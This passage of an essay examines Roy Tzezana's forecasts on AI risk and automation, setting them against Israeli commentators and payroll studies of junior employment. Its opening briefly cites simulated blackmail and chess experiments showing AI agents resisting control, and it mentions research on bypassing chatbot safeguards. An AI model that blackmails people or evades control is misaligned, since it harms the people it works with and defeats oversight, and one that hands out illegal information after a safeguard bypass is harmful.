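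Tzezana no longer treats the machines' obedience as a problem for another generation. In his October 2026 lecture to the Silicon Club, Blizovsky reports, he used chess experiments, simulated blackmail and the Hugging Face break-in to show how hard AI agents are to control, and called for isolating them, supervising them and testing their safety. The desert kites he opened with illustrate the same point as the reader's objection eight years earlier. His message differs from the one he gave in Jerusalem, though he does not appear to have said publicly that he changed his mind. The change need not be a retraction, because he can still fear the owners.

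### Other Israeli voices

Other Israelis who write about AI risk disagree about where the danger comes from. Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University is closest to Tzezana's earlier view. In 2025 he and his colleagues showed that people could bypass the safeguards of leading chatbots and obtain illegal information, a danger that comes entirely from the user.

Two others think the danger is people's growing reliance on AI, rather than a machine that rebels or a villain who owns it. Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, argues that people will give up privacy, freedom and judgment one decision at a time because AI keeps producing better-looking answers. Uzi Haddad of the Jerusalem College of Technology, interviewed by Kempinski (2026) in *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios*, fears that people will depend on AI until they can no longer think for themselves. Tzezana's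 kites could illustrate their argument as easily as his own, since the walls work only because each step seems harmless. But their argument calls for a different remedy, because isolation and safety tests would do nothing about a system that works perfectly and that people trust too much.

Irregular, an Israeli company that tests advanced models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, holds a view closer to Tzezana's current one. Its staff told Tal Shahaf of ynet in August 2026 that the world was approaching a dangerous point. Their warning carries some weight because they see the models before the public does, but their company also sells the testing.

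In *The Double Language of the AI Race*, Lior Zalmanson, who like Tzezana is at Tel Aviv University, finds a contradiction in how AI leaders talk to the public. For years they have said that their technology could reshape society and disrupt labour markets, and then they call for calm, as Altman did after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. This is close to the question Tzezana asked in 2018, here directed at companies that now say they want to be restrained.

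## Automation and work: his forecasts and the labour data

Tzezana's forecasts about work are easier to check than his forecasts about superintelligence, because they can be compared with payroll records. In January 2023 Israel Hayom asked him whether managers would dismiss employees whose work AI could do. He replied that this had already begun, but he didn't expect AI to replace everything a programmer does before AGI arrived. He thought AI would need to take over only about a tenth of a profession's tasks to severely disrupt it. He also said that senior managers in several industries were quietly testing whether AI could do their junior employees' work, and that many were finding it could.

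In task automation, AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, which can reduce hiring without abolishing the job. Tzezana gave the example of a company that could hire ten rookie programmers, or hire eight and fill the gap with AI. He thought it would obviously hire eight.

### Eight programmers instead of ten

His two figures don't quite match. If AI does a tenth of the work of ten programmers, nine are still needed. For eight to be enough, AI must do a fifth of the work, so each remaining programmer produces 25% more with its help.

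But automating a tenth of the tasks could reduce hiring by much more than his example suggests, because a firm usually hires few people compared with the number it already employs. Suppose a department has 60 programmers and enough new work for ten more. If AI takes over a tenth of the total work, the rest needs 63 people. The manager then hires three people instead of ten, a 70% cut in hiring, without dismissing anyone.

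This example assumes that the firm wants a fixed amount of software. If eight people can do the work of ten and the AI costs almost nothing, the labour cost of a program falls by a fifth. If customers then order a quarter more software, the firm needs all ten programmers again. Total spending on software would be the same as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the two jobs disappear only if customers spend less on software overall once it becomes cheaper. Tzezana doesn't discuss this. He is probably right about one manager with one year's budget, but over a decade cheaper software could easily create enough new work to bring the two jobs back.

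CTech's *War of the labor market* describes a study in which junior workers benefited most from AI at work, but the same uncertainty applies to this apparent rebuttal. When novices produce more, an employer may hire more of them because each is better value, or may find that fewer are enough.

### Superpowers, roots and plumbing

Tzezana was advising workers about AI before ChatGPT was released. At a New York conference in 2022, when he worked for SparkBeyond, he gave a talk on "the one man team". CTech's *You can be a super person with AI* (2022) quotes him promising "superpowers" to people with the curiosity to find AI tools and the tenacity to use them. He said everyone else would watch competitors fly overhead, because there was "no place for mediocrity any longer".

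This advice is sound for one ambitious person but less useful for a whole workforce, because most workers are close to average and an advantage over competitors disappears once the competitors have it too. Also, if one person does the work of a team, the other members have to look for other work.

Tzezana gave more detail in *Even programmers are starting to fear that ChatGPT will replace them*, his Hayadan column of 17 April 2023. A friend he calls L. ran a software division of about sixty people at a large technology company, and L.'s manager had asked whether ChatGPT could replace the junior programmers. L. tried ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot on some routine jobs. The code was inelegant but better than a beginner's, and L. could ask for changes as if speaking to an employee, without having to teach the tool anything. The code also contained small faults that only someone who could read code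 would have caught.

Tzezana then describes three ways to be a "big winner", drawing on the economists Tyler Cowen, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. People can become expert enough to direct AI and correct its work. They can be motivated generalists who pick up each new tool, like a 16-year-old who builds an app in a week and then a company around it. Or they can learn to think strategically and critically about what they want from AI and when it is wrong. He ends by asking readers who work out how to do all this to let him know.

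L. objected to the idea that one expert with AI could replace a whole department, because AI could not yet work out the next logical step itself. L. guessed that this ability was up to a decade away. Tzezana correctly expected it sooner. Within about two years, companies were selling coding agents that planned and carried out a series of steps on their own.

A month later, on 16 May 2023, he published a column comparing the future of work to a ficus tree. The summary in Hayadan's *The future of work* gives "lateral roots" as his answer to AI's threat to jobs but doesn't explain the phrase. Lateral roots spread sideways, so he probably means workers should develop several related skills instead of relying on one deep speciality. That would fit the generalist in his April column but fit the expert rather badly.

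In April 2023, Tzezana wrote that welders, cooks and taxi drivers were probably still in trouble in the coming decade, and that white-collar workers were now exposed as well. On Weisberg's podcast in 2026, he was much gloomier about high-tech and presented manual work as a safer alternative. Shapir reports that the trend analyst Adi Yoffe, who joined Tzezana in the discussion at the December conference, instead suggested splitting the full-time job into pieces.

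The headlines of the podcast and of Shapir's report give no date or number for the forecast, so it is too early to judge whether it is right. It does face a practical difficulty, because more than a tenth of Israel's employees work in high-tech. If even a modest share of them retrained as plumbers and electricians, they would push down the wages that had attracted them to those trades.

### What the payrolls show

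His 2023 forecast about junior workers has been properly tested. In August 2025, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson and his colleagues published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from the payroll company ADP. According to CBS News, ADP's clients employ a combined 25 million people. The records include ages and precise job titles, so the researchers could follow full-time workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI.

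According to The Decoder, employment fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI, while it grew by over 9% among those aged 35 to 49. Employment among young software developers fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Young people in less exposed jobs, such as health aides, did well. Axios' *AI is already taking jobs away from entry-level workers* (2025) gives the fall for young workers as 16%, and other reports of the study give 13%. Those figures are presumably larger because they measure how far young workers in exposed jobs fell behind young workers elsewhere.

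In June, Fortune (2026) reported newer figures from the same project, which showed employment of workers aged 35 to 40 growing at 2% and losses still at the entry level. The magazine's explanation was that AI automates tasks before whole jobs, starting with those that need no experience. Tzezana told Israel Hayom almost exactly the same thing.

He was less accurate about how employers would adjust. He said that people who couldn't use the technology would probably be fired or have their pay frozen. But Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers found changes in employment, with little change in pay. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. From early 2023, junior employment fell sharply in the adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline came from slower hiring rather than more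 departures, which fits the forecast of a company hiring eight people instead of ten better than the forecast of firings.

The timing leaves some doubt about the cause. In the year after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements for junior software developers fell by roughly 15% relative to those for experienced ones. The change appeared almost immediately, but few companies could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks. Interest rates were also rising, technology firms were reversing their pandemic hiring, and firms that need to save money often stop taking trainees first. Brynjolfsson's team say their analysis rules out interest rates and the pandemic as causes, and the losses extend beyond computer jobs. AI is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the fall, though perhaps not for its first months.

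Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a very different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

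The two studies measured different people. Humlum and Vestergaard started with workers who already had jobs, so their data on pay and hours left out graduates whom nobody had hired. Averages across all ages would also hide a loss among the youngest if older colleagues were doing well, as they were in the American data. Users in Denmark saved only about 3% of their working time, well below the 10% that Tzezana thought would set off the shockwave. The Danish result is good evidence against a general collapse in office work by 2024, but little evidence of whether companies were hiring beginners.

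Steven Sidley's column *Crossed wires* shows how the two pictures can coexist. It draws on research that suggests stability, but opens with a young relative who had just finished a master's degree in AI at a top European university and did not find the job offers he might have expected.

### From tasks to whole projects

AI tools have become far more capable since these studies. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about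 21%.

Within 13 months, AI went from almost never completing a paid project to completing two in five. The fall in junior employment that Brynjolfsson first reported came before this, when AI could do parts of the work but hardly ever all of it. That supports Tzezana's claim that AI can reduce employment by doing only parts of the work. Studies from 2023 and 2024, whatever they found, also predate this improvement, so they are a poor guide to what employers will do with the models of late 2026.

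A score of 41% does not mean that 41% of freelancers are redundant, because the projects come with a finished brief, and much of a freelancer's skill lies in finding out what the client wants. Somebody also has to identify the three in five results that are not good enough, as L. did with the faulty code. For now, the need for these skills protects experienced people far better than beginners.

### Gershoni's case for calm

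Hillel Gershoni, an Israeli researcher who wrote *Other People's Money*, thinks the whole discussion is too gloomy. Israel National News' *Researcher dismisses concerns for AI taking over job market* (2025) presents his view as a response to alarmism among futurists but names no futurists, and Gershoni does not mention Tzezana in the interview.

Tzezana tells Israel National News that panic about technology recurs about every two decades. He says computers replaced typists and refrigerators replaced ice sellers, but new jobs always appeared. He accepts that some junior programmers may lose their jobs while others use AI to become more productive, much as Ford's assembly line let unskilled workers build cars. If AI could one day produce everything people need, he expects something close to a paradise in which work is optional.

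Gershoni and the Tzezana of 2023 hardly disagree about junior programmers. Gershoni says that disruption often hurts younger people more because they have less experience and fewer resources, and the ADP records also show more harm to younger workers. His historical argument is about the total number of jobs over generations, so it can be entirely right even if people who graduated in 2024 fare badly for a decade.

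The paradise Gershoni describes is harder to accept. Refrigerators could not do the jobs that former ice sellers moved into, but an AI that produces everything could also do the new jobs. People would then need income other than wages, and whether they got it would depend on who owned the machines. Tzezana had asked about such ownership in *Rulers of the Future*, while Gershoni assumes the benefits would be shared.

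### Who has to adapt

In the Israel Hayom interview, the New York talk and the programmers column, Tzezana's remedies for the labour market are all steps for individuals. In the interview he calls for tight supervision of AI, but not for any measure on hiring, training or unemployment. He may have gone further since, because Weisberg's podcast also covers alternatives for the people AI harms most.

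Individual effort cannot solve the problem in Tzezana's example. When ten people apply for eight places, better preparation changes who gets them, but two applicants still go without. Adaptation helps the group only if it makes beginners so useful that companies want more of them, or if enough beginners start businesses. The 16-year-old with the app would count as a founder, but most graduates will not start a company.

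L.'s experience illustrates a second difficulty. He was pleased that he didn't have to mentor the AI, but juniors learn to spot the faults he spotted by being mentored. Two of Tzezana's three routes, expertise and critical judgment, depend heavily on skills that people usually acquire in the jobs he expects to shrink. A company that trains beginners pays for the training and may then lose them to a rival that doesn't train its own, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others.

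The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that most Israeli workers are likely to benefit from AI but that about a fifth are vulnerable to displacement. It recommends lifelong learning, including mid-career training. The Bank of Israel wants the state to ensure that suitable training is available. Avi Weiss, president of the Taub Center, a social policy institute, told The Jerusalem Post that the state must help the newly unemployed now and teach them skills that complement AI.

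Most of this is Tzezana's advice, paid for with public money. It would help a 45-year-old programmer who has lost a job more than a 23-year-old graduate who already has the training but has never had a job. Subsidies for first jobs, or apprenticeships whose cost companies share, would address the shortage of entry-level jobs more directly.

The economist Gil Epstein has studied programmers' employment by building scenarios, as a futurist might. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how fast organisations adopt it. He separates the policies a government can start immediately from those it should delay until it can see which scenario is unfolding.
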